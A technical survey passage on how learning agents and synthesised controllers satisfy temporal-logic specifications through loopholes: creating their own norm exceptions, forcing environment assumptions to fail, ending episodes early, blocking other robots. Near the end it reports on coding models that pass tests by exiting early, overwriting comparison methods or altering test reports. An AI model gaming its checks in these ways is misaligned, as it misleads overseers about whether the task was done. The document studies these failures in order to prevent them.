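The reward-only agent is also a weak baseline, since in three of its five failures it simply breaks the norm. An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward, like the taxi that waited for evening, would be a more informative comparison, but the table in the thesis doesn't include one.

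In uncertain environments, an agent that puts avoiding violations first can also end up idle, as on the risky depot floor. Alcaraz suggests that at each step the agent keep all actions within a tolerance margin of the best one, though someone has to choose that margin.

### Restraining bolts

A *restraining bolt* is another way of training agents to follow norms, and it uses temporal logic directly. The original version pairs each LTLf formula with a reward. An automaton tracks each formula, and the agent receives the reward whenever its trace so far satisfies the formula.

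Rewarding an agent for complying with norms works badly because the agent can satisfy a compliance formula vacuously, and so prolong an episode to collect rewards for obeying a norm that doesn't apply. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore introduced *normative restraining bolts*, which penalise violations instead.

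Each obligation becomes an LTLf formula that describes how to violate it. An obligation to do α whenever β holds becomes F(β ∧ ¬α), which is true once β has occurred without α. An obligation to achieve α before a deadline δ, starting when β holds, becomes F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)). Permissions become formulas that describe when the agent is exempt. When the automaton detects a violation, the agent receives a penalty and the automaton resets, so a second violation brings the same penalty as the first.

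Unlike the usual automaton reward, a normative restraining bolt gives the parcel robot no reward for staying in the dock. But it encodes the speed rule as a penalty for satisfying F(fast ∧ ¬late), which means driving fast at some point when the parcel is not late. A robot that waits until its parcel is late before driving fast avoids the penalty. Normative restraining bolts on their own therefore don't prevent norm avoidance, because they penalise only behaviour that satisfies the violation formula.

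According to AIhub, designers had to tune the penalties of the 2024 version by trial and error, which was especially awkward when norms conflicted, and they had no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates penalties that enforce the ranking. This calculation needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment.

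Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extended the method to neural networks in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026). The network receives the state of each automaton and the state of the game. They train policies with many different sets of penalties and keep the set that scores best on a measure the designer chooses, instead of calculating the penalties.

They also relax the strict ranking, because it would keep a self-driving car in its garage just as it keeps the parcel robot in its dock. Their measure allows slightly more frequent violations of an important norm in return for a large improvement elsewhere.

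In the Pac-Man maze, an agent without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, agents trained with DQN and PPO ate 0.009 and 0.005 per game. With permission to eat blue ghosts, the DQN agent ate 1.9 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ones per game. These results show good compliance, but they don't test norm avoidance because the agent couldn't create an exception. The permission depends only on a ghost's colour, which Pac-Man can't change.

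Another of their experiments may contain a different kind of evasion. They combined the vegan norm with a conflicting one, "hungry", which required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The DQN agent broke the hungry norm in 40.6% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in at least half of the games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. It won 18% of games. We can't tell from these rates whether it had learned to keep its score low or was just playing badly, but either way it satisfied both norms in those games, although they conflict for any Pac-Man whose score reaches 100.

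### Exceptions an agent may create

Creating an exception isn't always wrong. Dog adoptions increased during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Alcaraz cites research attributing this partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside. Someone who wanted a dog anyway has done nothing wrong by walking it. A rule against adopting dogs to escape the lockdown would also have stopped people who sincerely wanted one, since nobody can check their motives. People also have a right to adopt a dog even if they only want the walks.

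Alcaraz replies that artificial agents, unlike people, can't have insincere intentions and have no rights, so designers can require them to behave ideally and not just permissibly. The point about rights seems correct for a taxi or a tram. The point about intentions is plausible for an agent that only compares learned values, but less so for a language model, which can give a reason for its action that differs from the actual one.

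The two points above leave open which exceptions the designer would want the agent to create. Lex-O decides this from a list of goals that the designer has to write. In both tram cases, the tram waits so that more passengers can board. Waiting is wrong in the fifth case, where it counts as a way to earn more reward, but right in the sixth, where serving passengers at the busy stop is on the list. If a goal is missing from the list, Lex-O can classify legitimate behaviour as norm avoidance.

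The responsibility test is also applied to one agent at a time, and Alcaraz points out that two agents could defeat each other's norms. Suppose the depot has two robots, and each may use the staff corridor only if its own aisle is blocked. If each parks in the other's aisle, neither has blocked its own, so both exceptions count as external under the test.

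## Violating an environment assumption to escape a guarantee

A violated assumption can suspend a whole specification, whereas an exception suspends only one norm. Engineers often write specifications that apply only if the environment behaves as expected. If the environment violates this assumption, the system has no further requirements to meet, even if the system caused the violation.

Most of the work on this problem concerns *reactive synthesis*, in which an algorithm builds a controller from a formula, without training. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes synthesis as a game in which the environment chooses inputs and the system chooses outputs, alternating forever. A controller is correct if its trace satisfies the formula whatever the inputs are. If no correct controller exists, the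 specification is *unrealizable*.

Their example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two processes. It must eventually grant every request, but it may issue grants only while an access signal is on. The environment controls that signal, and by leaving it off it defeats every possible controller. The specification becomes realizable if the designer assumes that the signal is on infinitely often. The algorithm then looks for a controller that satisfies

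Ass → Gua,

where Ass stands for the assumptions about the environment and Gua for the guarantees the system must give. Like any implication, this formula is true whenever its left side is false.

### How a controller forces a violation

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player shortly before the end.

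Their formal example uses requests and grants, which we can read as button presses and deliveries in the depot. Only customers can press the button now. The specification is

(GF req ∧ G(req → X(¬req W del))) → G(req → X del).

W is "weak until", which works like U except that its right side doesn't ever have to become true. The formula assumes that customers keep pressing forever, and that after a press nobody presses again before a delivery. If both assumptions hold, the robot must deliver one step after every press.

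A robot that never delivers satisfies this formula:

1. A customer presses the button, and no delivery follows.
2. If a customer presses again, the second assumption fails.
3. If nobody presses again, the first assumption fails.

If nobody ever presses, the first assumption fails too. Customers therefore can't satisfy both assumptions, so the implication is true on every trace.

The vacuity test flags this robot because replacing the entire guarantee with false leaves the formula true. This is antecedent failure, where the antecedent is all the assumptions together. But the test would not flag a robot that serves customers on some executions and shuts them out on others, because the assumptions and the guarantee both hold on the executions where it serves them.

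### Four goals for a synthesised system

Bloem and colleagues argue that Ass → Gua expresses only the first of four goals for a good system:

- *Be correct*: fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- *Don't be lazy*: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never give up*: if some environments make success impossible, still succeed in the others.
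- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

They illustrate the differences by scoring each outcome. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hold | hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hold | fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

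The standard scores give the idle robot full marks. The error-resilient scores favour delivering if the robot can be sure of success. If it can't, as on the risky floor, trying to deliver may score 0, while forcing an assumption violation scores at least 1. The cooperative scores are the only ones under which breaking an assumption never helps by itself, because the score is higher when the assumptions hold, whether or not the guarantees are met.

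Other proposals change the condition for winning the game. Many synthesis tools work with *GR(1)*, a fragment of LTL whose assumptions and guarantees consist of safety properties and goals that must recur infinitely often. In GR(1) games, the system must satisfy its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. The idle robot loses under this rule because it misses a delivery before any customer has pressed twice. But Bloem and colleagues show that the rule stops working if the guarantee becomes G(req → F del). This formula sets no deadline for delivery, so the robot can again refuse to deliver until the assumptions fail.

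*Assume-guarantee synthesis* constructs the system and the environment together. Together they must meet both specifications, and each must still meet its own when the other is replaced by anything that meets the other's specification. This prevents the system from meeting its specification by making the environment violate its own, but it leaves some specifications with no solution. Suppose one process must send a signal infinitely often, but never twice in a row, and a second must repeat each signal one step later. If the second must also never stay silent for two steps in a row, both can succeed only if the first signals at every other step. The first process's specification allows it to signal less often, so assume-guarantee synthesis finds no solution.

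*Rational synthesis* proposes a strategy for every component, assuming that each pursues its own goal. One version looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no component can do better by changing only its own strategy. This rules out the idle robot, because the system has to achieve its goal, not just satisfy the implication. But the system can still make the environment's goal unattainable while achieving its own. This is an equilibrium because the environment has no better strategy to switch to.

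### Well-separated specifications

A designer can also check the specification for this problem before building anything. A specification is *well-separated* if the system cannot force the environment to violate its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built tools that detect specifications without this property and compute a strategy the system could use to force a violation. They ran the tools on 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was common.

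Their tools also find a *core*, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. In the depot, the core contains both assumptions. Customers could keep pressing forever if repeated presses were allowed, and they could avoid repeated presses by never pressing. The two assumptions depend on the robot's deliveries only when combined, so reviewing them one at a time would miss the fault.

A related check swaps the players' roles and tests whether the environment can guarantee Ass whatever the system does. If it can, no controller can force a violation. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong, since an environment may need some cooperation from the system even in a sensible design.

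The algorithm in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) repairs an unrealizable specification by automatically adding an assumption that the environment can satisfy without constraining the system. It tries to make this assumption as weak as possible. In a simplified hardware example, the environment can block all grants by sending "cancel" forever. Assuming that it never sends "cancel" makes the specification realizable, but the resulting controller would ignore the signal. Infinitely many weaker assumptions also work, and finding a smallest set of the fairness conditions the algorithm uses is NP-hard.

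A result in Brenguier's *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2018) justifies the swapped-role condition. Brenguier calls an assumption *output-restrictive* if, after some history on which it could still hold, the system has a strategy that makes it fail. The system can then satisfy the implication trivially by playing that strategy. Brenguier proves that an assumption is not output-restrictive exactly when the environment can enforce it after every history on which it could still hold.

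The owners can repair the depot specification by replacing the assumption that presses never stop with the assumptions that somebody presses at least once and that another press follows every delivery. If the robot now refuses to deliver, the first customer can wait forever without breaking an assumption. The guarantee then fails while the assumptions hold, so the robot loses. A robot that delivers promptly still receives presses forever.

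### Keeping the assumptions possible

Sometimes the designer can't make the environment assumptions independent of the system. For example, two robots in a narrow building can always get in each other's way. The designer can instead require that the controller not exploit this dependence to escape its guarantees.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, use a maze of three columns and two rows to demonstrate the problem. The rows are connected only through the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that another robot keeps visiting the other two corners. Neither robot can enter an occupied cell.

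The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy that blocks the other robot, although a sensible strategy would be to wait until it has gone through the passage and then follow it. Once the other robot has gone up, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the passage instead. In both cases the other robot can't complete its rounds, which violates the environment assumption and so satisfies the controlled robot's specification.

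Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called *non-conflictingness*. After every finite sequence of moves, some continuation must still fulfil the environment's recurring goals. This rules out both parking strategies, because once the robot has parked for good, no continuation takes the other robot to both its corners again and again.

The usual GR(1) algorithm finds winning states with three nested loops that grow and shrink sets of states until they stop changing. It can give the same rank to a state from which the robot can force a visit to its goal and a state from which the robot can only stop the environment from reaching the environment's goal. A strategy built from these ranks therefore has no way to separate the two cases. The new algorithm adds a fourth loop, which admits a state of the second kind only if a path to the robot's goal still exists. If the robot could reach all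 its goals while the environment missed one, the method first adds the missed goal to the robot's list.

The version that works on whole sets of states still has a worst-case bound quadratic in the number of states, but on the mazes the new algorithm was about ten times slower and produced much larger controllers.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
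| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every controller in the middle column blocks the other robot, which partly explains their small size, since a robot that parks forever has little to keep track of. When Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible, the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds for the 3 × 20 maze, and the new one needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds. The new algorithm therefore still needs more states and time when both have to solve the actual task, but the difference is smaller.

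Non-conflictingness also assumes that the environment can use any path the controller leaves open. Suppose the other robot must return to the lower left to recharge before continuing to the upper right. If the controlled robot has already moved into the passage behind it, the other robot cannot recharge and so cannot reach the upper right, even though the upper right is still formally reachable.

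In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) pursue the same aim with controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even where the specification allows it. They also give faster ways to detect specifications that need such a controller.

### Degrees of cooperation

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) defines degrees of cooperation. It distinguishes between assumptions, guarantees and combinations of them that the controller enforces and those that only remain possible at every point. Seven such requirements can be combined in 128 ways, only 15 of which differ in meaning.

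An example with an IT provider illustrates the levels. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the provider must eventually either deliver a new one or send a technician to repair it and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic blockades eventually clear, but the provider can itself block the road. All five behaviours below satisfy Ass → Gua.

| What the provider keeps doing | Guarantee | Assumptions |
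| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | impossible once the computer breaks | impossible |
| Blocks the road but delivers supplies | remains possible | impossible |
| Sends a technician with supplies | holds if the assumptions do | remain possible |
| Delivers new computers but blocks the road | certain | impossible |
| Delivers new computers and leaves the road clear | certain | remain possible |

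In the second row, the guarantee can still be met because a broken computer may start working again by itself. The designer has to choose between the third and fourth rows, which have no natural order because one favours the assumptions and the other the guarantee.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* constructs a controller at the highest achievable level, and the controller moves up a level while running if the environment's behaviour allows it. The levels require the good outcome to remain possible at every point. Synthesis with witnesses has a weaker requirement, that just one good execution exists, so the controller could do anything once the environment departed from that execution. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of an LTL specification, as it is for ordinary LTL synthesis. GR(1) methods are much faster but apply to fewer formulas.

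### Good-enough synthesis

*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) replaces written assumptions with a general condition on inputs. An input sequence is *hopeful* if some output sequence would satisfy the specification together with it. A good-enough system must satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence, but it may fail on the rest.

For example, a system might have to issue a grant infinitely often when there is a request, and withhold one infinitely often when there is no request. No system can ensure this, because requests may never come or never stop. But a system that issues a grant exactly when there is a request succeeds on every input sequence that makes success possible. Almagor and Kupferman show that finding such "good-enough" systems for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis.

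This rules out giving up while success is still possible, but a system can still force a violation of the assumption, because any system that satisfies its specification on all inputs is good enough. The depot robot that never delivers satisfies Ass → Gua on all inputs, so it is good enough.

Removing the assumptions and keeping only the guarantee doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a robot must deliver through a door infinitely often, and people control the door. An input sequence is hopeful if the door is open infinitely often. The robot could wait where it stops people from opening the door, and deliver whenever the door opens anyway. This strategy succeeds on every hopeful sequence, but in practice no hopeful sequence ever occurs.

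### When a learning agent can influence the assumption

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer describe a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to a pilot's commands. It must keep the total force free of jitter, on the assumption that the pilot's commands stay well behaved. Those commands depend partly on the forces the pilot feels, so the stabiliser might satisfy its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic commands that violate this assumption.

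This hypothetical example shows what a learner would gain by causing the assumption to fail. Let a be the probability that the assumption holds under a policy, and g the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption does. The probability of satisfying Ass → Gua is 1 − a(1 − g), the same expression as for the robot that chooses whether to press its button. Suppose g is 0.95. If the pilot's commands are well behaved on 90% of flights, the stabiliser satisfies the specification with probability 0.955. If it provokes the pilot so that the commands are well behaved on only 10% of flights, the probability rises to 0.995.

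Non-conflictingness would not prevent this, because it requires only that good behaviour by the pilot remain possible, whether its probability is 10% or 90%. For a learner, the relevant measure is how much the policy lowers the probability that the assumption holds, compared with a reference policy such as one that adds no force.

The requirement is also difficult to turn into a reward. Majumdar and colleagues point out that non-conflictingness is not a property of individual traces. It depends on what the environment could have done at each point, and a trace shows only what it did. The usual automaton reads one trace at a time, so it can't compute a reward for non-conflictingness.

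A reward for Ass ∧ Gua is easy to compute and removes the incentive to provoke the pilot. The stabiliser then scores 0.855 when it leaves the pilot alone and 0.095 when it provokes erratic commands. But it could score 0.95 by overriding the pilot so that the commands are always well behaved. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* ranks enforcing both the assumptions and the guarantees highest. That ranking makes sense for a bus protocol, but enforcing an assumption about a person means controlling that person.

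Scores that adjust for difficulty create a similar incentive. Almagor and Kupferman suggest judging a cleaning robot by comparing the number of rooms it cleans with the number whose doors are open, for example as a ratio. A robot that cleans three of five open rooms then scores 0.6. In their model only the environment moves the doors, but a robot that learned to push the other two shut would score 1.

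A well-separation check on the formula might not reveal any of this, because it uses the designer's model of what the environment can do. A synthesised controller can exploit only the influence over the environment that the model includes, whereas a learner can exploit any influence that exists where it trains. Brenguier proves that the environment can always enforce an assumption that mentions only inputs, provided at least one input sequence satisfies it. "The door is open infinitely often" therefore passes the check. The model lets the environment choose any inputs, but the people in the building may be unable to open the door if a robot is standing in front of it.

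## Ending the episode early under finite-trace semantics

As the first section showed, the parcel robot can also satisfy its formula by ending the shift at once, which leaves the one-step trace ∅. LTLf evaluates a formula only over the steps that took place, so an agent that controls the length of its trace can limit how many steps the formula covers.

### What changes at the last step

On a one-step trace, G p holds if p does. In LTLf, X φ ("next φ") is false at the last step, whatever φ is, because that step has no successor. The *weak next* operator, written N φ, is true there and agrees with X φ at every other step.

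Suppose the depot's owners want the robot to pull aside on the step after any alarm. They could write G(alarm → X aside), using strong next, or G(alarm → N aside), using weak next. A robot that ends its shift on the step when the alarm sounds violates the first formula and satisfies the second. If the robot succeeds in pulling aside after 90% of alarms, then under weak next it does better to end the shift, which satisfies the formula with probability 1 instead of 0.9. Under strong next, it does better to try to pull aside, because ending the shift satisfies the formula with probability 0.

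On an infinite trace, GF gate requires a patrol robot to be at the gate infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that on a finite trace, it requires only that the robot be at the gate on the last step. The requirement still applies at that step, when no later visit is possible. FG gate, which normally means that the robot eventually stays at the gate for good, has the same meaning as GF gate on a finite trace. The robot can therefore satisfy either formula by visiting the gate once and ending the episode there.

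With two gates, the duty becomes impossible, because GF north ∧ GF south requires the robot to be at both gates on the last step. The SpecRLBench task from the first section has the same problem over finite traces. The trace must end in the blue zone, and the robot must visit green at or after that last visit to blue, so the two zones would have to overlap. A designer would probably notice an agent that never succeeds, but the problem with the one-gate robot is harder to notice because that robot succeeds every time.

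The parcel formula, which has the form G(ψ → F φ), keeps a sensible meaning on finite traces. As De Giacomo and Vardi observe, it still requires every ψ to have a φ at the same step or later, before the trace ends. A robot that presses the button and then ends its shift without delivering the parcel violates the formula. It can benefit from stopping only when no delivery is due.

### Who decides when the trace ends

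Suppose now that the robot starts its shift on the floor, where every step has a crash risk of 0.01. It satisfies G ¬crash with probability 0.99 over one step, 0.90 over ten and about 0.37 over 100. On an infinite trace the probability is 0 for every policy that stays on the floor, so the formula can't be used to rank those policies. Finite traces make a ranking possible, but the shortest trace ranks highest.

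If the agent has a stop action, the best policy for G ¬crash is to use it at once.

Other environments have no stop action but have terminal states, such as a loading bay whose door locks behind the robot and ends the episode. A robot ten steps from that bay can drive in and satisfy G ¬crash with probability 0.90 instead of 0.37. A designer might overlook the bay as a way to stop, but an agent exploring at random may find it.

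A fixed horizon of 100 steps removes both exits. The robot can still exploit the last step if it knows when that step comes, for instance by arriving at the gate on step 100. A fixed horizon can also penalise a faultless robot. Suppose a customer presses the button once per shift, with equal probability at each step, and a delivery takes three steps. A press on any of the last three steps leaves too little time, so even a perfect robot fails on 3% of shifts.

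### How learning systems score unfinished formulas

Training episodes end, so every implementation needs a rule for formulas that are still undecided at that point. Xu and Fekri (2022), in *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options*, give a positive reward when a formula becomes true and a negative one when it becomes false. G ¬lake can never be confirmed during an episode, because the agent could always enter the lake later. If the agent has not entered the lake by the end, Xu and Fekri treat the formula as satisfied and give the positive reward then.

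They describe this reward as coming at the maximum episode length, which would make it a fixed-horizon rule. But their episodes also end at terminal states. An implementation that gave the reward at any ending would favour short episodes, because the chance of having avoided a crash and the discount both shrink with each step. With a crash risk of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for an unviolated G ¬crash is worth 0.98 in expectation after one step and 0.13 after 100 steps, when the chance of no crash and the discount have each fallen to 0.37.

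*Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by excluding such formulas. It allows only *co-safe* LTL, in which a finite stretch of behaviour is always enough to show that a satisfied formula is true. The agent receives a reward of 1 when its behaviour has shown this and 0 otherwise, so an agent that reaches a dead end gets no reward for having stayed safe until then.

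In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a trace without an explicit end marker counts as incomplete and unsatisfied, even if it contains no violation. This rule prevents one part of the software from treating a trace as finished while another treats it as still running. It does not reduce the incentive to end an episode early, since one safe step followed by the marker satisfies G ¬bomb.

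*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) keeps the infinite-trace semantics and the usual reward for each visit to an accepting state. An agent that ends the episode early misses the rewards for all later visits, so a patrol robot has a reason to keep going.

### Judging a trace that was cut short

Hardware engineers faced the same question in simulation, where a test stops after a limited time even though the chip would keep running. In the 2003 paper *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues defined three ways to judge such a trace. The *weak* view resolves doubt in the formula's favor, so F p holds on every finite trace, because p might have occurred later. The *strong* view requires conclusive evidence, so G q holds on no finite trace, because q might have failed later. The *neutral* view is the ordinary finite-trace semantics.

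Whether to use the strong or the weak view depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who runs a test until it confirms the correct output can use the strong view. The weak view is fairer for a monitor that runs alongside somebody else's test, because the monitor doesn't control the test's length and an obligation may be unmet only because the test ended too soon. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can end its own test.

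The same paper proves that a trace satisfies a formula weakly exactly when all its prefixes do, and strongly exactly when all its extensions do. So whatever the formula, an agent scored on the weak view can never lose by stopping sooner, and one scored on the strong view can never lose by continuing. Neither guarantee holds under the neutral view, where a robot with a delivery due may gain by continuing, while one with nothing due can only lose.

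Research on *runtime monitoring*, in which a program checks a running system against a formula, adds verdicts beyond true and false. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart start from a three-valued logic in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*. Its verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Their four-valued version splits the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the formula is true or false under the neutral view. The five scoring rules give these results for the parcel formula.

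| Shift | Weak | Neutral | Strong | Three-valued | Four-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends at once | true | true | false | inconclusive | possibly true |
| Presses, delivers, ends | true | true | false | inconclusive | possibly true |
| Presses, ends before arriving | true | false | false | inconclusive | possibly false |
| Crashes | false | false | false | false | false |

None of the five distinguishes ending the episode at once from delivering the parcel. Under the weak view, a robot that abandons its parcel on the way also passes. Under the strong view, every shift fails, so a robot trained on it would receive no reward. The four-valued verdicts show that a success is provisional, but the owners still have to decide how much reward "possibly true" should earn.

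Resets are a practical case of the weak view. Eisner and colleagues treat a hardware reset as cutting the trace short and cancelling all outstanding obligations. If the depot's owners wrote the same rule for their robot and it could reset itself, it could press the button, reset, and have no obligations left. The reset would then be an exception that the robot can create, like the lateness that allowed it to drive fast.

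### Operators that expire at random

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) define *geometric LTL* (GLTL) in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. Each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so neither the agent nor a preset time limit determines when checking stops. "Eventually p" fails if it expires before p happens, and "always q" succeeds if it expires before q fails.

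They wanted to make learning possible. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a good state with certainty and another does so with probability 0.9999 per step. On infinite traces, the first satisfies "always good" with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, and no fixed number of trials is always enough to tell such actions apart. With an operator that expires, a small error in the estimated risk causes only a small error in the satisfaction probability.

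If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the robot on the risky floor satisfies G ¬crash with probability 0.91. If it expires with probability 0.01 per step, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.50. The robot can't make "always" expire sooner, but it can still go somewhere safe and wait. If a locked loading bay is safe, driving into it helps as much as it did before.

Expiry also creates a new way to escape an obligation, because under Littman and colleagues' transition rules, "always" can expire successfully while a delivery is still due. Suppose both operators in G(req → F del) expire with probability 0.1 per step, and the robot presses the button on its first step and never delivers. The formula succeeds if G expires first and fails if F expires first or both expire on the same step. The robot therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0.09/0.19, or about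 0.47.

### Formulas that keep their meaning

Some formulas mean much the same on finite and infinite traces, and a designer can check for this before training. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali extended each finite trace with endless steps in which a special proposition, *end*, is true and all others are false. They call a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if it always has the same truth value on the finite trace as on the extended one. Any tool that decides whether an LTL formula is valid can run the check.

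They applied it to the 18 patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and all but one passed. The exception is a rule that tasks a and b may not come directly after one another, which DECLARE writes with a strong next. On finite traces, this means that a also cannot be the last task, which no published description of the pattern had mentioned. Replacing the strong next with a weak one fixes the problem.

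The alarm rule needs the opposite choice. G(alarm → N aside) fails the check because a trace that ends at the alarm satisfies it but the extended trace does not. G(alarm → X aside) passes, but the patrol formula GF gate fails. The check therefore finds formulas that an agent can satisfy by choosing what is true at the last step.

The parcel formula passes the check, although a robot can satisfy it by ending the shift at once. The result also depends on how the designer names the propositions. G ¬crash passes, but G intact, which might express the same requirement, fails because *intact* becomes false after the episode ends.

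Designers also need to be careful when simplifying formulas. *GF gate* and *FG gate* are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones, so a tool that swaps them may change the task. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) identifies classes of formulas for which equivalence is the same on finite and infinite traces. For example, "eventually P or eventually R" is equivalent to "eventually (P or R)" on both.

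A newer logic called LTLf+ can express duties that must recur by applying finite-trace formulas to prefixes of an infinite trace. A quantifier in front of an LTLf formula requires it to hold on some prefix, every prefix, infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. The two-gate patrol becomes possible again, because infinitely many prefixes can end at the north gate and infinitely many others at the south gate. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) give the first translation from LTL to LTLf+ in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*. Building an automaton this way is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but tools can use the simpler automata for finite traces in intermediate steps.

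### Early endings in practice

The documented cases involve ordinary or learned rewards, not temporal logic formulas. The case closest to a formula comes from training language models to write code. A test harness may count a program as correct if it exits normally and no assertion has failed, which amounts to checking G ¬failure on the run. A program can then pass by exiting normally before it reaches the first assertion.

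*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a training environment with this weakness. Its system prompt describes the trick and gives an example, a function that should search a list but only calls Python's exit command with a success code. A model that exits early in this environment has therefore not discovered the trick unaided. The synthetic training documents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describe reward hacks that include exiting early, overwriting the methods that compare outputs, and altering the test reports.

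*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared versions of one imitation learning algorithm, in which an agent learns a reward from demonstrations. The learned rewards were always positive, always negative, or neutral, meaning they could be either. With positive rewards, agents ran every episode to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, where episodes can end in other ways, agents with negative rewards ended episodes without doing the task. Their episodes were shorter than those of agents with neutral rewards, but their success rate was lower.

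This happens because the agent receives a value of zero after the episode ends, which is worse than a series of positive rewards and better than a series of negative ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves in general that idealised agents seek or avoid termination depending on the sign of their rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a three-state test of this. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias for early or late endings does well on one and badly on the other.

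The same applies to an agent trained on a formula if the designer adds a penalty for each step. Suppose the parcel robot loses 1 per step and gains 10 for a delivery that takes 20 steps. A crash ends the episode and carries no extra penalty. Delivering and then stopping gives a total reward of −10, while crashing on the first step gives −1.

### Removing the incentive to stop

Many systems end the episode when the agent violates a constraint. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that an ideal policy never violates one, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards, and shorter episodes speed up learning. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to move, a fall ends the episode and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling only if the character would otherwise earn positive rewards.

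It is safer to treat a violation as an *absorbing state*. The automaton stays in the crashed state, the formula counts as false, and the agent's total includes the penalties for the remaining steps. Under a 100-step limit, the robot that crashes on the first step then scores −100 instead of −1. The simulator can still stop at the crash, provided the learning algorithm adds the penalties for the other 99 steps.

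*CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, rejects ending the episode at every violation as overly conservative, because an agent that always stops at a violation never learns to recover from one. *CaT* instead cuts off future rewards with a probability that grows with the size of the violation, while the simulation keeps running. This suits limits that a robot may briefly exceed, but not G ¬crash, which a single crash makes false.

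Absorbing states deal with violations, but the robot can also end the episode before it has violated anything. The table compares the probability of satisfying each objective when the robot starts on the floor. The robot has a 0.01 probability of crashing at each step, wherever it is, and a delivery takes 20 steps.

| Objective | Ends after step 1 | Waits until step 20, ends | Delivers at step 20, ends | Delivers at step 20, stays until step 100 |
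| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G ¬crash | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| G ¬crash, fixed 100 steps | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0.37 |
| G ¬crash, at least 20 steps | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| ¬crash U del | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| G ¬crash ∧ F del | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A fixed horizon removes the advantage of stopping, but a robot that waits for all 100 steps scores 0.37, the same as the one that delivers. If part of the depot were safer than the rest, waiting there would score highest.

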